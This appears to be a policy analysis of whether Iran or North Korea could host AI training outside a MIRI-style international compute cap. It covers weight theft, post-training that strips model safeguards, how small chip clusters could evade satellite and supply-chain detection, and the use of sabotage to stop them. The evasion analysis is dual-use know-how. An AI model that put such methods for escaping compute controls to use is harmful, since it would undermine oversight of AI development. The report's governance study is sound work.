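By late 2025 nobody had publicly attributed a theft of frontier weights to either country. The 2026 findings on Kimsuky and Fountain of Wisdom also point to public models. But this is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a thief would want to keep quiet and a company might not notice the theft or might not disclose it.

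The value of a stolen model depends on how far the best open-weight model lags behind it. If the lag is only four months, the thief gains a four-month head start over anyone with an internet connection. A theft is worth much more if the company has a model it considers too dangerous to release, or if an agreement limits the publication of weights.

### Whether post-training could close the gap

A state with a copy of a model's weights can change the model through post-training. This can improve the model's Korean or Persian, teach it the format of military reports, or make it better at using particular software. It can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

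Post-training might also make a downloaded model better than the version its developers published. The method would be reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers. The best-known example is DeepSeek's use of it on V3's base model. The first stage took about 101,000 H800 chip-hours and raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. The whole process that produced R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, around 5% of the amount used to train V3.

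The table shows how long such work would take on a Level 3 cluster and on one server. It treats an H800 as equal to an H100. The last row assumes that xAI spent half of Grok 4's training computation on reinforcement learning, as its launch presentation suggested.

| | Chip-hours | On 290 H100s (Level 3) | On one server of eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 post-training | 5,000 | 17 hours | 26 days |
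| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | 21 days | 2 years |
| MiniMax M1 reinforcement learning | 258,000 | 37 days | 4 years |
| Grok 4 reinforcement learning | 123 million | 48 years | 1,800 years |

A state that assembled a Level 3 cluster could therefore repeat R1's reinforcement learning in three weeks. Reinforcement learning also suits scattered chips better than ordinary training does, because most of the machines only generate answers and need updated weights occasionally. In 2025 the American company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model called INTELLECT-2 this way, on computers spread around the world. It was only slightly better at mathematics and coding than the open-weight model it started from.

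INTELLECT-2's small gain shows the main problem with this approach. R1 improved so much because V3's base model had had hardly any reinforcement learning. The open-weight models of 2026 have already had a great deal, so the easy gains have been made before anyone downloads the models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found, from more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, that scores level off toward a ceiling as computation increases. Better methods can raise the ceiling, but finding them takes more experiments. If Grok 4 is typical, the leading companies now use as much computation for reinforcement learning as a Level 1 run would have left for everything else.

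Memory is another constraint. Full post-training of a trillion-weight model needs the memory of 200 H100s, as much as ordinary training does. Methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need less, and one server could fully post-train a model of about 30 billion weights. But a state using a model of that size would be starting from a less capable one.

Reinforcement learning is more promising for a narrow purpose. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A government could use all its chips to train one such skill that commercial developers neglect or withhold. A few hundred H100s might be enough to make a downloaded model the best available at that skill, at least for a while. There is no public sign that either country has tried this.

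Any such lead would be hard to keep, because a newly released model can outperform an older one that has had months of specialised post-training. The state would then have to download the new model and repeat that work. It would depend on foreign developers for every new base model, and if they stopped publishing weights, it would be left with the last model it had copied.

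## What an agreement would have to do about them

The worry about training havens rests on four claims. A limit on training binds only the states that accept it. A state outside the agreement can gather the chips, power and people for a run above the limit. The resulting model would be dangerous. The agreement's members couldn't find and stop the run in time. A country is a threat of this kind only if all four are true of it.

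### What the MIRI draft proposes

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal, which would cap training at Level 3. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants no one to build *superintelligence* (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task) until someone knows how to do it safely. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

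Training runs would be capped at 10²⁴ FLOP, and those above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members could keep using older models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but could post-train them with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

Members would also have 120 days to move every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, those chips would take five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. Either way, a small unregistered cluster would be a slow way to break the cap.

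Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Selling them other advanced chips would also need authorisation. A non-member could still rent monitored chips inside a member state for permitted work, although according to the draft's notes, members could end that access too.

The draft also allows "protective actions". If a member has credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the site. Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, so an Iranian run just over 10²⁴ FLOP would seem to qualify, even if the resulting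 model was worse than models anyone can download.

In a post on states outside the agreement, MIRI describes three risks besides that of a non-member building superintelligence itself. A member could secretly move banned research to a non-member's territory. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who emigrated could help a non-member a great deal. A member that doubted anyone could stop an outside project might also abandon the agreement and join the race.

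A secret partner could use North Korean territory, which other governments are afraid to bomb, but it would have to bring its own chips and trust Pyongyang not to keep them or copy the weights. Researchers are more likely to go to Iran because it has a large diaspora, though few of its scholars abroad have returned. The draft agreement would forbid citizens of member states from assisting banned research anywhere, and MIRI wants the coalition to pay for safer jobs for former AI developers.

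### Whether every state has to join

An agreement can bind the companies and governments that would supply Iran, even though it can't bind Iran itself. This is why MIRI says "Partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" if the coalition controls the equipment for making chips and monitors large clusters. MIRI does want every country that already has very large numbers of AI chips to join, but neither Iran nor North Korea has that many. It also concedes that an agreement that doesn't cover the whole world can't remove the risk entirely.

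*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) comes closer to supporting universal membership. Its draft treaty is open to all states. Each member would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP at home, declare its large concentrations of advanced hardware and report suspected violations to the Security Council. Wide membership would make a cap look less like a rule that two superpowers imposed on everyone else, and would put more territory under inspection. But the treaty relies on each government to enforce it at home, which is a weak safeguard against a government that wants to break it.

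Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a voluntary halt would work. They argue that militaries want the capabilities a halt would forbid, and that states will break a treaty with no force behind it. They propose that the great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them a monopoly on advanced AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threats would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort before wider hostilities, strikes on data centres.

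This deterrence depends on rational opponents, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep large numbers of chips away from "rogue regimes". Their advice on Iran and North Korea is therefore close to MIRI's. They disagree with MIRI mainly about whether the United States and China could trust each other enough to stop.

### What the members could withhold

American law already forbids selling accelerators to either country. The main change under the MIRI draft would be to require China to refuse such sales too, and to register the chips its grey market depends on. Members would have to give 14 days' notice of every AI chip transfer and get the coalition's approval. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. As registration approached, some owners of these chips would have good reason to sell them quickly to any willing buyer, since buying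 would become much harder afterwards.

North Korea's nuclear programme is the usual reason for doubting that such controls would hold. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. It kept building weapons through a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people and then through two decades of UN sanctions. This record is a serious reason to doubt that economic pressure alone would make Pyongyang give up something it considers essential.

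North Korea could build most of its nuclear programme at home. It mines its own uranium, and its engineers based their plutonium reactor at Yongbyon on a British design that was already public. Pakistani centrifuge technology helped with enrichment, but North Korea no longer needed the supplier once its engineers had learned to copy it. North Korea cannot copy Nvidia's H100 AI chip, however. Making one depends on a handful of suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

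Accelerators also lose their value quickly, unlike plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years. One H100 does the work of about fifty P100s, which are six years older. Chips wear out too, though MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast. In Meta's log of its Llama 3 training, accelerators or their memory caused about half of the 419 interruptions, a rate of roughly 8 or 9% of the chips a year. If each such fault destroyed a chip and the owner couldn't replace it, a hoard of 290 would shrink to around 185 in five years.

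A small arsenal of old bombs still deters an invasion, but an old AI model gives a state no similar advantage if its rivals have better ones. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore good evidence of North Korea's determination, but poor evidence that it could build and maintain a large cluster. The comparison is less reassuring about a small cluster, because 37 servers are far easier to hide than a reactor.

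### When a small run becomes dangerous

A model that either country trained on a Level 3 cluster today would add no new danger, because both can already download a better one. The concern would be greater if the agreement's members had stopped frontier training and better methods let a country outside it do more with the same chips.

Suppose the members decide that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the best methods on the day the agreement starts, would be too dangerous. If the computation needed for the same ability falls to a third each year, training an equally capable model three years later would take 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 27, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Some 215 H100s could complete that run in 100 days, and it would be below the cap. The chips would fit in 27 servers, which either country could plausibly smuggle in.

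The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months. Their 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or a fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the fall was about fourfold a year.

The last two columns of the table show how much this rate affects the time until a 100-day run on a fixed cluster could match a frontier run of late 2026, assumed to use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For Level 2 the gap is a factor of 125, so if the compute needed falls to a third each year, the gap closes in ln 125 ÷ ln 3, or 4.4 years.

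| Yearly fall in computation needed | H100s for the same ability after three years | Years until Level 2 matches the 2026 frontier | Years until Level 3 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3-fold | 39 | 3 | 5 |
| 3-fold | 215 | 4 | 7 |
| 1.8-fold | 990 | 8 | 13 |
| 1.4-fold (a third of the threefold pace) | 1,900 | 13 | 21 |

These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues measured how well models up to 2023 predicted text, and the same trend may not hold for other abilities or at every scale. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credit one invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, or about two years of average progress.

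MIRI proposes restricting the research as well as the training. Its draft would ban work that makes general AI much more capable for the same computation, along with work on training across many unmonitored sites. The bottom row of the table shows what this might achieve. In a post on secret projects, MIRI gives a gut estimate that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate.

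Limits on chips alone wouldn't stop the research. The same post cites an early study in which about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that researchers are complying, including ways to find covert projects and monitor high-risk organisations. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, so the list is a starting point and doesn't prove that a research ban would work.

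Iran could continue this research more easily than it could build a cluster, since it has capable graduates and much of the work needs few chips. North Korea has fewer published researchers and less contact with the field. MIRI expects that a state short of chips would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage in computing power. That seems right for either country working alone, but either could benefit from methods published or leaked elsewhere.

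A fixed cap has a related weakness among members, who could also legally train the 7 × 10²³ FLOP model. Miotti provides for a yearly review and expects the threshold will have to come down. The MIRI draft lets the coalition's technical director lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree.

### Finding a hidden cluster

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three jobs: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips from going unmonitored, and finding chips that are already hidden. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impractical as the size of a dangerous cluster falls.

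Chip accounting starts with the makers' sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15% of the chips, but it was looking only for large sites, so governments could do better. Still, a Level 3 cluster is less than a ten-thousandth of the 3.4 million chips held by smaller or unknown owners.

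Satellite images can show a large data centre's cooling plant, substation and power lines. Infrared images can also help, because a building full of working chips stays at a nearly constant temperature day and night. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, and may not distinguish it from other industrial buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining images with records from suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment, then inspecting suspicious sites.

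Satellites can probably find undeclared data centres easily only if the centres are large, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that finding them is easy. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 H100s. A Level 1 cluster uses 20 times that much power, a Level 2 cluster slightly less than the limit and a Level 3 cluster a twenty-fifth of it.

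The table gives the MIRI draft's ratings for checks between countries. The ratings are Scher and colleagues' judgements, not test results. The last column covers whether each method would work without the host government's consent.

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Usable in Iran or North Korea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | somewhat | no | yes |
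| Power use | very useful | very useful | no | no | partly, from images of power lines |
| Supply-chain records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | only records held by sellers abroad |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | no |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | rarely |

The methods that still work for small clusters mostly need access that a non-member can refuse. At Level 3, the members would be left with sellers' records, spies, and investigations of smugglers. Spies are more likely to succeed in Iran, where Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents in 2018, than in North Korea, where few people can leave or speak to foreigners.

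A bunker makes the search harder. Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, but North Korea digs for many other purposes. Cooling water might not reveal a small site either. A Level 2 cluster releasing its 8 megawatts of heat into a river that carries 50 cubic metres of water a second would warm the river by only 0.04°C once the heat had fully mixed. A Level 1 cluster would warm it by almost 1°C, which a thermal survey would be much more likely to detect.

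North Korea's enrichment programme is an uncomfortable precedent. Foreign analysts had watched the reactor at Yongbyon for decades, but outsiders learned of a modern centrifuge hall at the same site only when North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists in 2010.

### Stopping a run after finding it

Members may have little time to act after they find the cluster. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach the cap in 12 days and 100 in about four months. Importing a large cluster and getting it working takes much longer than that, so the members' best chance is to intercept the chips beforehand.

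If they missed that chance in Iran, they could probably still stop a large training run. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, and the United States and Israel have since bombed Iranian nuclear sites and an AI centre. MIRI cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear work as an example of how to deal with a state that pursues forbidden technology. But Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, so one successful attack may only delay a determined government.

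The same threat is much less believable against North Korea. Under the MIRI draft, members promise not to retaliate for a justified protective action, but a nuclear-armed non-member has made no such promise. Sabotage would also be hard. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a Stuxnet-style attack on North Korea's nuclear programme and failed because its agents couldn't reach the isolated computers that ran the programme.

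*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a system of mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and has the means to disrupt them. The agreement's members would struggle to see or disrupt projects in North Korea. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns more generally that when nuclear powers fear losing their weapons to a sudden attack, they become more likely to launch on ambiguous signs. North Korea could easily mistake a raid on a computing bunker for the start of an attack on its missiles.

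How much force seems justified depends on how dangerous the training run seems. MIRI argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would do almost anything to prevent it, including destroying another country's AI infrastructure. Even on that view, a war with North Korea over a model weaker than today's free ones would not be justified. The case for force gets stronger only if efficiency gains have made such a cluster dangerous, and by then it may also be too small to find.

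### Four changes that could create a host

China could give Iran or North Korea 11,600 Ascend chips for a Level 2 cluster without much difficulty. If China had joined the MIRI agreement, the gift would be a breach, and the coalition's registers should show that the chips were missing. But a short-notice inspection needs the consent of every member of the governing council, initially only the United States and China, so China could block one on its own territory. The United States would then have to rely on its own intelligence. If Russia stayed outside the agreement, it could pass on whatever chips it had, which makes Russia's membership more valuable than Iran's or North Korea's.

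*Sanctions relief for Iran.* A nuclear deal might restore Iran's access to banks and shipping but not to AI chips. Under the MIRI draft, members would refuse to sell chips to countries that hadn't joined, so a deal on sanctions wouldn't end the refusal. If Iran joined, chip sales to it would carry a presumption of approval. Iran could then build a Level 2 data centre legally, under inspection, and withdraw later. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its registered clusters during that time, but a government that intended to cheat might refuse. North Korea declared that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect after one day, although the treaty requires three months' notice.

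Governments would negotiate for years before an agreement took effect and registration began, and anyone who wanted unmonitored chips could buy them in that time. MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide. Even 3% of the low figure would be enough for Level 3 if it reached Iran or North Korea. Level 2 would take more than half of the low figure or about 1% of the high one. This seems the most likely way for either country to become a host on a small scale, because it needs no patron and happens before the new controls exist. Keeping better records of chip sales now would reduce the danger. Some of the hoarded chips would fail with age, but compute requirements could fall faster than the chips wore out.

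*A lower cap.* If methods improve, the members might cut the limit to 10²³ FLOP. A 100-day run of that size needs only 29 H100s, or four servers, and one of 10²² FLOP needs three chips. Iran and North Korea could then host a banned run, but so could many companies and universities, so singling out two sanctioned states would make little sense. The chips that matter would be too few and too scattered to find, which is the problem Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

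### What members could do about use

A cap on training doesn't stop either country from using models that already exist. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using published weights, so their draft limits only how far members may modify them. A non-member could ignore the limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, but it is fairly strict for members. DeepSeek's 147,000 chip-hours of work on R1 would have exceeded it if the chips averaged more than about 19% of their 16-bit peak.

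Miotti goes further and would ban possessing or using AI systems above the cap. The ban would cover DeepSeek-V3 and most models people use today. Members could close their own commercial services, but they couldn't recover every downloaded copy, and a non-member would have no reason to delete its copies.

Limits on future publication are more practical, since a developer can still withhold weights it hasn't released. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would judge a technology by whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and would withhold weights that could cause a catastrophe. The limits would hurt researchers, small companies and poorer countries that depend on open-weight models. China would have to restrain its own developers, who publish many of the best such models.

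The benefit would depend on timing. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so if publication and large-scale training stopped on the same day, Iran and North Korea would keep models nearly as good as everyone else's. An agreement would achieve much more if it took effect after a closed model gained a dangerous new ability but before an open-weight model matched it.

Securing the closed models would matter more under an agreement than it does now. Today a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones, but if large-scale training stopped, a stolen copy of one of the best closed models would stay near the frontier for years. According to *Against racing to AGI*, AI companies are generally thought to be secure against at most the third-weakest of RAND's five groups of attackers. Members should therefore guard the weights of their strongest models as closely as the chips,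 and keep few copies. Inspectors would need the same security, because the MIRI draft lets them ask for saved copies of models trained under the cap.

Refusing to sell chips would limit use as well as training, because running many copies of a model takes thousands of chips. MIRI argues that non-members without many chips couldn't operate the best models at a competitive cost. That matters to a company selling an AI service but hardly to an intelligence agency that needs only one or two servers.

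If Iran or North Korea joined, it would have to declare its sites, admit inspectors and let them enter a suspicious building within 24 hours. This would help at Levels 2 and 3, where satellites are least reliable. But either government could still hide a cluster elsewhere, and North Korea, which has expelled nuclear inspectors before, is unlikely to let foreigners search its military bunkers. Membership would do even less to limit the use of existing models, because the draft permits members to run them. Two servers with eight H100s each fall just within the limit for unregistered chips, so North Korea's hackers could run a trillion-weight model on them without breaking the agreement.
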